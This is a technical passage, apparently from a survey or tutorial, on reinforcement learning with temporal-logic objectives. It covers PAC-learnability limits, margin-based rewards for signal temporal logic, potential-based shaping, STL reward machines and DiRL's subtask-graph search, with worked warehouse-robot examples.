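For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. It grows in proportion to 1/p, while the numbers of states and actions, ε and δ stay the same. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no function of those four quantities, polynomial or not, gives enough samples for every p.

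Alur and colleagues' proof for "always b" has the same form. The agent can stay in s₀ or move to s₂, and b holds in both. One of them is safe forever, but from the other the agent has a small probability of entering a state where b does not hold. If that probability is small enough, the learner probably never sees this happen and cannot tell which state is safe.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every infinite-horizon formula by showing that each has a pattern of labels that satisfies it if repeated forever, although after any number of repetitions some other continuation would violate it. (For some formulas, "satisfy" and "violate" are swapped.) For the patrol, the pattern could be "X, E", and the other continuation a corridor with no labels. They then label the states so that an agent waiting in g keeps repeating the pattern. Going to h continues the pattern forever, and going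 to q starts the other continuation. The run satisfies the formula exactly if it reaches h, so the bound on N applies again. A finitary formula has no such pattern because nothing after step H can change whether it is satisfied.

### Experiments with existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each pairing one of five rewards for LTL with one of three learning methods (Q-learning and two related ones). The rewards included the sink of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the test with g, h and q, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, Yang and colleagues ran the training many times and estimated how often the final policy was within 0.1 of optimal.

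For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, so these algorithms do work on such problems if they run for long enough. The smaller p was, the more samples an algorithm needed to reach a success rate of 0.9, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell whether 10,000 samples are enough. The 15 algorithms gave similar results, and so did a test on a grid with traps. The theorem is about the worst case, and Alur and colleagues suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

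### Setting a deadline

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to give the task a deadline of H steps. Suppose the agent must reach h within H = 100 steps and p is 0.000001. Even the best policy then succeeds with probability of about 0.0001, so every policy is within 0.1 of the best and the learner does not need to see the rare transition. The user knows H because it is part of the task.

For the positive half of their theorem, Yang and colleagues translate a finitary formula into a reward on the product MDP and apply an algorithm that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs at most

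|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

samples, where |S| now counts the states of the product. For 100 product states, four actions, H = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹³. A real learner may need far fewer, but a guarantee that holds in every environment can be too expensive to use even when it exists.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general sufficient condition for PAC-learnability. Roughly, an objective is computably continuous if enough initial steps of a run determine the objective's value to any desired accuracy, and a program can compute how many steps are needed. Discounted LTL meets this condition because late events hardly change its value.

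### Knowing the smallest transition probability or the graph

A user who wants to keep the original formula has to know something about T. Many algorithms require a lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. After enough tries, the learner can then rule out transitions it has not seen. For example, if p_min = 0.001 and an action can lead from some state to s′, the chance of never reaching s′ in 6,905 tries of that action in that state is at most 0.1%. Once the learner has found all the possible transitions, it can identify the accepting end components and then only has to reach one.

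Someone who wrote the simulator may be able to read p_min from the code. In the grids of Bozkurt and colleagues, for example, the robot slips to each side with probability 0.1. On a physical robot, nobody has measured the rarest events, so the user has to guess p_min. A guess that is too low wastes samples, and one that is too high invalidates the guarantee, possibly without any sign in the data. In the warehouse with continuous positions, p_min may not exist, because the robot can end up at infinitely many points.

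Another option is to know the environment's graph, meaning which transitions are possible. The usual example is Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu's algorithm in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014). Alur and colleagues say it needs the graph, while Yang and colleagues say its guarantee depends on the time the environment takes to reach a steady state.

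Knowing the graph alone cannot be enough. Suppose that when the agent leaves g after taking a₁, it goes to h 90% of the time and to q 10% of the time, and that a₂ reverses these percentages. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. Both environments now have the same graph, but the learner can't tell which action is better until it sees the agent leave g, which still takes about 1/p samples. The user therefore also needs some measure of time. The graph is often available for a grid or a board game, but the time until a steady state depends on the unknown probabilities.

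### Knowing how long things take

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) bases its guarantee on a recurrence time. Under a policy that always takes the same action in a given state of the product, a run eventually settles in an end component. The policy's ε-recurrence time R is the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run visits every state of such a component at least twice. The recurrence time of the environment is the largest R over all such policies.

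The ω-PAC algorithm estimates the transition probabilities. It treats an action in a state as known after trying it there k times. Until then, it assumes that the action leads straight to success, which encourages the agent to try it. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for these estimates, runs it for R steps and updates the estimates. It stops when every action the policy could take within R steps is known. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of optimal, and the number of samples is polynomial in |S|, |A|, R, 1/ε and 1/δ.

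Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and R was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k gives about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and this guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes, and every run they observed ended with an optimal policy, which suggests that a much smaller k would have been enough.

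A user is unlikely to know R, since it depends on T and on the slowest policy as well as the best. Perez and colleagues show how to bound it using p_min:

R ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

On the grid, the smallest transition probability is 0.2, so the bound is about 22 billion steps, but the true value is 19. The bound is so loose because it allows for an agent that has to make |S| unlikely moves in a row.

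For reachability, the expected conditional distance, which Jakub Svoboda and colleagues introduced for MDPs in 2024, is easier to interpret. It is the average number of steps to the goal, counting only the runs that get there. If this average is L for an optimal policy, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε of the policy's successful runs take longer than L/ε steps. A deadline of L/ε steps therefore lowers its success probability by at most ε. The learner can then use a finite-horizon algorithm and still have a guarantee for the original task, which it would not have if the user simply imposed a deadline. If L = 50 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 500 steps.

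*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The players learn separately, and neither sees the other's states or actions. The paper proves that both can learn near-optimal strategies from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the game, the conditional distance, 1/ε and 1/δ.

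Of these quantities, the conditional distance is probably the one a user is most likely to know. Someone who runs a warehouse knows roughly how long a delivery takes with current methods, but the best policy may be slower and succeed more often. For recurring tasks such as the patrol, the learner must also find out which states allow it to continue forever, and it cannot work this out from the time needed to reach a goal.

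### Intervals instead of a fixed tolerance

An algorithm can also report how much it has learned. Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger published one in 2019 that runs for as long as the user allows, then returns a policy and an ε. If it has learned too little, ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The calculation uses a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success from each state. Suppose the agent has tried an action 1,000 times, reaching the goal 700 times and a dead end 300 times. With 99% confidence for each frequency, the true probabilities are within about 0.05 of 0.70 and 0.30. The algorithm therefore assigns 0.65 to the goal and 0.25 to the dead end, leaving 0.10 unassigned. Counting this remainder as failure gives a lower bound of 0.65 on the action's probability of success, and counting it as success gives an upper bound of 0.75.

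The method needs an extra step when the agent can stay in a loop forever, because the upper bounds can then remain at 1, like the estimates in undiscounted Q-learning. This step merges the loop into a single state and considers only the ways out of it. Before merging, the algorithm uses p_min to establish with enough confidence that it has seen every possible transition in the loop. In the example with g, h and q, a learner that has never seen the agent leave g might otherwise treat leaving as impossible. So the user no longer has to choose ε in advance, but still has to know p_min.

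### Regret bounds

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, limit the total loss during training. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

An algorithm is regret-free if its average regret over K episodes, R(K)/K, approaches 0 as K grows. One such algorithm first uses p_min to learn the transition graph, then works out from it which states the agent should reach and which it should avoid. In each episode, it picks the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data and follows the best policy for them until a deadline. Its regret grows like √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the user can stop once the bound on the average regret is low enough. In a test on a grid, the algorithm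 needed fewer episodes to converge than ω-PAC.

The bound multiplies √K by a large factor that depends on the longest deadline, which in the worst case grows like 1/p_min^|S|. With ten states, four actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case bound is still larger than K after 10²⁰ episodes, so it is uninformative because the regret can never exceed K. The deadlines the algorithm computes during training may be much shorter, and the user can put those into the bound instead.

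An algorithm with low average regret can also keep producing occasional bad policies forever. For example, it could output a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After K episodes it would have done so about √K times, and its average regret would still approach 0.

### Guessing the unknown probability

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that rules out such recurring failures without knowing p_min. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and runs a PAC algorithm whose tolerance and failure probability are also 1/2ᵏ. The PAC guarantee holds from the first stage in which 1/2ᵏ is no larger than the true p_min. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, as in the algorithm of Le and colleagues. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy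 within the tolerance must be optimal.

Suppose p_min is 0.001 and the gap is 0.01. The tolerance is then small enough from stage 7 and the guess from stage 10. The chance that any stage from the tenth onwards returns a non-optimal policy is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + … = 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. But p_min and the gap are unknown during learning, so there is no way to tell from which stage this bound holds.

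## Dense rewards from degrees of satisfaction

If a task has a deadline, and a run earns 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the specification. But the learner may rarely receive the 1. Suppose a robot moving at random completes any given leg of its task with probability 1/20. It will complete a task with three legs about once in 8,000 episodes. A run that misses the last region by a few centimetres earns 0, as does one that never leaves A, so the reward doesn't show the learner which policy to improve.

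Many methods therefore make the reward denser by giving failed runs different amounts of extra reward, depending on how nearly they satisfied the formula, how far they progressed through an automaton, or both.

### From true and false to a margin

Quantitative semantics are rules for reading a formula as a number. They start with predicates that compare a quantity with a threshold. The predicate f(s) < c has the value c − f(s), so "the robot is less than 1 metre from the goal" has the value 0.3 at a distance of 0.7 metres and −4 at a distance of 5. Most papers call this value the robustness degree, but it has nothing to do with whether an objective is robust to small changes in T. "Margin" is less ambiguous. The margins of longer formulas follow from those of their parts:

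- ¬φ has minus the margin of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two margins, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- Eventually φ has the largest margin that φ reaches at any step.
- Always φ has the smallest.

A run with a positive margin satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative margin violates it.

Suppose that the warehouse has a loading bay B, and the task is Eventually B ∧ Always ¬O. A run of three steps has these margins:

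| Step | Margin of B | Margin of ¬O |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Eventually B has the margin max(−3, −1, 0.5) = 0.5, and Always ¬O has the margin min(2, 0.4, 1) = 0.4. The margin of the whole formula is the smaller of these, 0.4. If the margins are distances in metres, the robot could have been up to 0.4 metres off course at every step without failing. If the run had stopped after two steps, its margin would have been −1, better than the −3 it would have had after one.

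The 0.4 comes from a single step and a single part of the formula. If the robot drove further into the bay and raised its last goal margin to 0.9, the result would still be 0.4. This matters most when several parts of a task are still failing. If a robot must visit X, E and C in any order and its best margins for them are −5, −2 and −1, the margin for the whole task is −5. It stays at −5 even if the robot learns to reach both E and C, because the minimum depends only on the worst part.

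### Q-learning for signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to real-valued signals and puts a time limit on them. For example, Eventually[0,7] p means that p must hold at some time in the next seven units. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted Q-learning to formulas of the form Eventually[0,T] φ or Always[0,T] φ, where φ refers only to a short stretch of time. There were two obstacles. The robot's current position does not show whether φ holds, and Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the margin is a maximum or a minimum. Their method for Eventually[0,T] φ works as follows:

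1. Replace each state with the last τ states, where τ is the number needed to evaluate φ.
2. Approximate the maximum of the margins x₁, …, xₙ by (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)). This is never too low, and it is too high by at most (log n)/β. With β = 50 and eight steps, the error is at most 0.04.
3. Drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β, since a larger sum also has a larger logarithm. What remains is a sum, so the agent can receive e^(βx) at each step, where x is the margin of φ over the last τ states.
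4. Run ordinary Q-learning with these states and rewards.

For Always[0,T] φ, the reward is −e^(−βx), where x is the satisfaction margin of φ. Setting x to 1 if φ holds and 0 if it does not changes the objective from maximising the margin to maximising the satisfaction probability.

According to their main theorem, the resulting policy is worse than the best one by at most (log n)/β. This holds if each policy always produces the same run, but it can fail when moves are random, because the policy with the highest average of e^(βx) may not have the highest average of x. For example, one policy might always reach a margin of 0.5, while another reaches a margin of 1 in 1% of runs and −1 in the rest. With β = 50, the reward is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for a step with margin 0.5 and about 5 × 10²¹ for a step with margin 1, so the second policy has a far higher expected reward even though it fails 99% of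 the time.

Aksaray and colleagues tested both versions on small grids where the robot moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.93. In the first task, it had to enter a region within seven steps. Both versions succeeded in at least 99.9% of 1,000 test runs, but the policy trained on margins went deeper into the region, with an average margin of 1.50 against 0.52. In the second task, the robot had to visit two regions in every two-step window until the end of the run. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on margins succeeded in 93.6% of 500 test runs and the one trained on probability in 73.2%. A policy that actually maximised the probability of success would have done at least as well as the other, so the objective itself can't explain the difference. Aksaray and colleagues attribute it to partial credit. A reward based on the margin is higher for a robot that almost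 keeps to the schedule than for one that wanders about, but a reward based only on success is not.

The main drawback is the number of states. The second grid has only 16 cells, but a two-step window requires histories of three states, and there are 676 of these. A ten-step window would require about 3.3 billion histories. Liao, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards*, also criticises the method for scaling badly with the size of the environment and the length of the specification.

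### Truncated LTL

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) give the whole margin as a single reward at the end of the run, so they need neither the histories nor the sum of exponentials. They also object to STL's compulsory time limits. A user who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to say how long the robot may take to open the door, and a bad guess could make the task impossible. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), makes time limits optional and applies to finite runs of any length.

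Q-learning works poorly when the only reward comes at the end of a long run, so Li and colleagues use relative entropy policy search. The algorithm samples a batch of runs with the current policy and weights each run in proportion to e^(R/η), where R is the run's margin. It then moves the policy towards the runs with the highest weights, choosing η so that the new policy stays close to the old one. This method only needs to compare whole runs, and it works with continuous states and actions. The reward still comes only once per run, but its value now differs between almost all failed runs.

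They first tested TLTL on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a hand-written reward based on distances did about as well as the TLTL reward, once they had tuned its coefficients. When the arm had to visit three goals in order, the TLTL reward worked much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward for reaching the goals in the right order. They measured success by the TLTL margin itself, which favours the method trained on it.

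The test on a physical Baxter robot is more convincing because its results are success counts. The robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster without touching the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. It trained for 80 rounds of ten runs, and each run lasted about six seconds. The policy trained on the TLTL margin then succeeded in all ten trials, while the policy trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper.

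Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the minimum ignores all parts but the worst, because the learner then works on whatever is currently holding the task back. But this works only if the margins have comparable scales. Baxter's gripper position ranges from 0 to 100, while the arm's distance from the slot is a fraction of a metre. A gripper 30 units too far open would have a margin of −30 and an arm half a metre from the slot a margin of −0.5, so the learner would ignore the arm until the gripper was almost perfect. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper margins by hand.

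A smoothed minimum, such as −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)), changes when any one of the margins changes. With β = 5, the margins 0.5 and 0.4 from the loading-bay run give 0.31, and raising the 0.5 to 0.9 increases this to 0.38. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) uses a smoothed margin as the reward, proves that it gives guarantees similar to those of the exact margin, and reports significantly faster learning.

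### The SPECTRL compiler

A margin calculated at the end of a run gives the policy no memory of which subtasks it has completed. SPECTRL's 2019 compiler therefore combines margins with an automaton. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) calls the result a task monitor. Unlike a reward machine, a task monitor has registers, which are variables that store real numbers.

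For the task (Eventually X; Eventually C) Ensuring ¬O, the monitor has four states:

- q₀: the robot still has to reach X.
- q₁: the robot has reached X, and register x₁ holds the margin with which it did so.
- q₂: the robot may go on to C, because x₁ and the smallest obstacle margin so far are both positive.
- q₃: the robot has reached C, and register x₂ holds the margin. This is the final state.

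A third register, x₃, records the smallest margin so far between the robot and the obstacle O. A run that ends in q₃ receives a reward of min(x₁, x₂, x₃), and any other run receives −∞.

A robot that enters X at the edge can count the visit at once with a margin of 0.1, or drive to the middle and count it there with a margin of 0.9. The policy decides through an extra action, much as it chooses the jumps of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.

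To give unfinished runs a useful reward, the compiler replaces −∞ with

α + 2K(d − D) + L.

The first kind of partial credit, α, is for getting close to completing the current subtask. It is the largest margin the run has reached for any transition out of the monitor's present state since the monitor entered that state. The second is for the number of stages completed, measured by d, the length of the longest path from the monitor's start to its present state. D is the largest possible d, K is an upper bound on the size of α, and L is lower than any reward for a finished run.

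Suppose D is 3 and all margins lie between −10 and 10, so K can be 10 and L can be −10. A robot that gets within 5 metres of the centre of X has α = 1 − 5 = −4 and d = 0, and earns −4 − 60 − 10 = −74. A robot that visits X and then gets within 7 metres of the centre of C has α = −6 and d = 2, and earns −6 − 20 − 10 = −36. No unfinished run can earn more than −20, and every finished run earns more than −10.

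Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the shaped reward never reverses the original reward's ranking of two runs. In a deterministic MDP with a fixed starting state, each deterministic policy produces a single run, so the best policy stays the best. They claim no guarantee for stochastic environments, where the average over runs matters as well as their order. Suppose one policy finishes with a margin of 0.5 half the time and otherwise earns −74, while another always stops just outside C with α = −0.1. The first has an average reward of −36.75 and the second −30.1, so the policy that never finishes ranks higher under the shaped reward. The original reward can't distinguish the two policies, since any chance of failure makes the average −∞.

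The experiments nevertheless used a stochastic environment, in which a point robot with limited fuel and slightly random movements had 40 steps to complete each of seven tasks. The simplest was to reach one point without entering an obstacle, and the hardest was to visit five points in order. Training combined the compiler with augmented random search, an algorithm that tries small random changes to the policy. The reported success rates were at least 97% on every task. On the five easier tasks, all five training runs came close to 100%, but on the sequences of four and five points, only four of the five runs did.

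With the TLTL margin as its reward, the same algorithm did about as well on three of the simpler tasks, at least in some runs, but poorly on sequences of three or more points. One reason is that its neural network received only the robot's current state. Li and colleagues had used separate policy parameters for every time step, which may have made up for the lack of memory. The monitor provides memory, but without the replacement for −∞, the algorithm learned only if it happened to find a policy that finished the task, which rarely happens on long sequences.

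Walls also make distance a poor guide. In a later comparison by Jothimurugan and colleagues, DiRL quickly learned a task in the nine-room environment that the SPECTRL compiler could not learn.

### Shaping terms that cancel

The SPECTRL compiler can favour the wrong policy because a robot that fails keeps its partial credit. Potential-based shaping, which Camacho and colleagues use with reward machines, takes it back. Each step from u to u′ earns an extra γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where the potential Φ assigns a number to each automaton state. Over a run of N steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

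(γΦ(u₁) − Φ(u₀)) + γ(γΦ(u₂) − Φ(u₁)) + … + γ^(N−1)(γΦ(u_N) − Φ(u_(N−1))).

Each potential except the first and last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, γΦ(u₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(u₁) from the second. What remains is

γ^N Φ(u_N) − Φ(u₀).

If the potential is 0 whenever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(u₀). This doesn't depend on what the robot does, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Unlike the SPECTRL compiler's guarantee, this holds for every transition function T, deterministic or not.

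In the toy warehouse, where the robot must visit X, return to A and then visit E, the potential could be the number of completed legs, 0, 1 and 2, with 0 again at the end. For γ = 0.9, a robot that takes the direct route earns these extra rewards:

| Move | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| A to X | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.90 |
| X to A | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| A to E | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 |

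The robot receives extra reward after the first two legs. On the third, all of that extra reward is subtracted, and the robot receives the reward for the task itself.

The potential must also return to 0 when an episode ends in failure or at the deadline. Suppose it doesn't, the finished state has potential 3, and there is no discounting. A policy that finishes 40% of the time and otherwise never leaves A earns 0.4 × (1 + 3) = 1.6 on average, while one that always completes two legs and stops earns 2 without ever finishing. If runs never end, the cancellation works as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γ^N Φ(u_N) then approaches 0. The shaping must use the same discount factor as the learner.

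Shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward does not match the specification. For example, a discounted reward can fail to match an infinite-horizon formula.

The potential can also depend on the robot's position, so it can include a margin. For example, it could be the number of completed legs minus a small multiple of the distance to the next region. The robot would then get a signal at almost every step. Even a bad potential, such as one based on straight-line distance in a building full of walls, leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can slow learning.

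### When the margin prefers the wrong policy

No such guarantee applies when the margin is itself the objective. Suppose that the robot can reach the loading bay through either of two aisles. In the narrow aisle it always passes the shelves with 0.1 metres to spare. In the wide aisle it usually has 2 metres to spare, but 40% of the time it skids and ends up half a metre inside an obstacle. If the bay is large enough for the obstacles to determine the margin, the two policies compare as follows:

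| Route | Satisfaction probability | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow aisle | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wide aisle | 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

A learner that maximises the expected margin chooses the wide aisle and fails 40% of the time. Any run with a positive margin satisfies the formula, but the average margin can be positive even when some runs fail. This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, where the run with the largest margin satisfies the formula if any run has a positive margin.

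Capping the margin reduces the problem. If margins are capped at ±0.1, the narrow aisle still scores 0.1 and the wide one only 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. As the cap approaches 0, the ranking comes to match the ranking by satisfaction probability. But a tight cap removes the partial credit, because a robot 3 metres from the bay earns the same reward as one 1 metre away.

Aksaray and colleagues' results show why people use margins anyway. On their second task, the policy trained on margins also succeeded more often. An objective with a slightly wrong optimum can produce a better policy than the correct objective if the learner would remain far from the correct objective's optimum.

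### Signal temporal logic in reward machines

Two papers from 2026 combine STL with reward machines. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) lets an STL formula trigger a transition in a machine that the designer still writes by hand. The machine can therefore react to a condition that has lasted for several steps, such as following another car too closely for ten steps, without extra states to count the steps. During an episode, a monitoring program calculates an interval that must contain the formula's final margin. A transition can then fire when, for example, the lower end of the interval is above zero.

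One use is to detect when a robot has stopped making progress. In a version of the cart-pole task, a cart balancing a pole had to go to a region on the left and then to one on the right. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the cart reached the left region and 10 per step in the right one. Some policies kept the cart on the left, where it received 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart had stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas without the second machine some remained at about 800. The problem arose because the hand-written reward kept rewarding the cart for staying where it was, whereas a potential would have rewarded it only once for getting there. The paper mentions a similar use of STL for shaping as future work.

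They also compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on grids where the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 × 12, their method earned an average reward of 0.98 and PPO alone earned 0.20. The reported average and standard deviation for PPO match one successful training run out of five, with a reward of 0 for the others. But the formulas in this task only check whether the agent has the key and has opened the door, which ordinary labels could do, so the comparison shows the benefit of a reward machine rather than of STL.

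Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build the machine automatically from any STL formula. Their aim is to avoid the long histories of earlier methods. They reject the expected margin as an objective because it can favour policies that do very well on a few runs and often fail. Their construction has three main parts:

- A program translates the formula into an automaton with a clock. Where the formula offers a choice, the agent makes it through an extra action. Where several requirements must all hold, the automaton splits into copies.
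- The machine keeps a list of clock values. If a robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target, every visit can add an entry to the list. Each entry has a weight, and the weights always add up to 1.
- The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in accepting states, and the theory uses the scheme with two discount factors from 2019.

Margins affect only how the weights move. The machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a robot 0.1 units inside a region might count as 60% inside and 40% outside. A robot well inside the region counts as 100% inside and earns nothing more by going further in, much as if the margin were capped.

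Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The theorem doesn't cover policies with lower returns, and the way the weights split suggests that little could be guaranteed about them. If a formula joins two requirements with "and", each copy gets half the weight. A policy that always meets one requirement and never the other can earn about 0.5, more than a policy that meets both 40% of the time and neither otherwise.

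They tested the method in five simulated environments, including cart-pole and several robot arms. The robot had to move a given point, such as its fingertip, to one side and then to the other without going too far. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either side. The competing methods used the STL margin as their reward and represented the past with a recurrent network or a list of the last 5, 50 or 500 positions. All methods used PPO for 400,000 steps, with five training runs each.

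On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a 100% success rate and outperformed the other methods everywhere except on the Fetch robot arm, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the other methods did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible success rate. Both discount factors were 0.99 in these tests, so the results do not depend on the theory's condition that one factor be much closer to 1 than the other.

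A second version of the machine, which used true-or-false conditions instead of gradual ones, succeeded almost as often, though usually by smaller margins. In these environments, the higher success rates therefore came mainly from the machine's memory and its rewards for progress, while the degrees of satisfaction mostly made successful runs safer. The memory can hold only a limited number of entries (50 in the tests). When it is full, the machine discards any new entry and counts its weight as a failure, so a formula with many overlapping deadlines can lose reward even when the robot meets all of them.

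## Splitting a specification into subtasks

A denser reward helps a robot finish a subtask it has started, but not choose between subtasks. The warehouse robot must visit either X or E, then C, without entering O. A compiled reward gives similar credit for reaching X and E, even though there is no direct path from E to C.

### How a single reward leads to the wrong region

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each stage it completes. It has learned to reach X with probability 0.9 and E with probability 0.95, but it can't yet get to C from either. E gives the higher expected reward, so the robot settles on E. Even after long training, it reaches C from E with probability only 0.05, so its expected reward is 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 1.00. If it had settled on X, it could have learned to reach C from there with probability 0.8, for an expected reward of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62.

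The best policy for this reward goes through X, but the learner may never find it. Most algorithms change a policy a little at a time, and small changes tend to lower the reward because a robot that heads for a point between X and E reaches neither. Potential-based shaping has the same problem if the potential depends only on the automaton state, because X and E lead to the same state. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues call this myopic learning and recommend planning over the subtasks in the specification.

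### The abstract graph

DiRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues published in 2021, first turns a SPECTRL formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region, meaning a set of states, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another while obeying a safety condition. The graph has a start vertex, one or more final vertices and no cycles. A program builds it using one rule for each SPECTRL construct:

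- Eventually p produces a start vertex, a final vertex for the region p, and an edge from one to the other.
- φ Ensuring p keeps the graph of φ but adds "stay in p" to the safety condition of every edge.
- φ₁; φ₂ removes the start vertex of the second graph. It then draws an edge from each final vertex of the first graph to each vertex that the removed one led to.
- φ₁ or φ₂ merges the two start vertices.

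For the warehouse formula, ((Eventually X or Eventually E); Eventually C) Ensuring ¬O, the "or" produces the edges A → X and A → E. The sequencing adds the edges X → C and E → C, and Ensuring adds the constraint "avoid O" to all four edges.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that an infinite run satisfies the formula if and only if it follows some path from the start vertex to a final vertex and obeys the safety condition on each edge. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. The warehouse formula, for example, has six operators, and its graph has four vertices.

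This bound is far below the worst case for LTL, whose deterministic automata can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, partly because SPECTRL has no "and" for combining tasks. A user who wants the robot to visit ten regions in any order would have to write out the possible orders. Even if orders with the same beginning share vertices, the graph would have almost 10 million vertices, whereas an automaton for this task needs only 1,024 states.

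### Searching the graph while training

DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge using a standard learning algorithm, with rewards based on the margins for reaching the next region and staying safe. It then runs the policy many times to estimate P, the probability of completing the subtask, and sets the cost of the edge to

c = −log P.

Adding the costs along a path corresponds to multiplying its probabilities, so the path with the lowest total cost has the highest product of probabilities. In the warehouse, the path through X has a total cost of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The path through E has a total cost of 0.05 + 3.00 = 3.05 and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

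To find the cheapest path, DiRL uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that processes vertices in order of their distance from the start. The distance of a vertex is the cost of the cheapest known path to it. No edge has a negative cost, so if the costs are fixed, no detour can provide a cheaper path to the nearest unprocessed vertex. DiRL trains the edges leaving a vertex only when the search processes that vertex:

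| Vertex processed | Distance from A | Edges trained | Distances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A to X, A to E | X 0.11, E 0.05 |
| E | 0.05 | E to C | C 3.05 |
| X | 0.11 | X to C | C 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | none | search ends |

The search tries E before X because E is easier to reach. A myopic learner makes the same choice and gets stuck with it. But the search then finds that C is 3.05 away through E, while X is 0.11 away, so it processes X next and finds the better route.

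In this example, DiRL has to train all four edges. If the robot could get from A to E only 60% of the time, E would have a distance of 0.51. The search would process X, then C at a distance of 0.33, and stop without training the edge from E to C.

To train the policy for X to C, DiRL also needs start states in X. It gets them by running the policy it has already trained for A to X and recording the states in which successful runs enter X. If it used points spread evenly over X instead, it would spend training on places the robot never reaches, and the policy might do badly in the places it does reach. The search works forwards from A, so DiRL always has a trained route to a region by the time it processes that region.

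This assumes the simulator can be reset to a previously visited state. If it can't, the learner can begin every training run at A and use the trained policy to drive to X, starting again whenever the policy fails to get there.

The finished policy follows the policy for A to X until the robot enters X, then switches to the one for X to C. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that it satisfies the formula with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the cost of the path, so at least 0.72 here. The true probability can be higher because a run may satisfy the formula another way, such as when the robot strays into E on its way to X and ends up in C by accident.

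### Tests in rooms and with a robot arm

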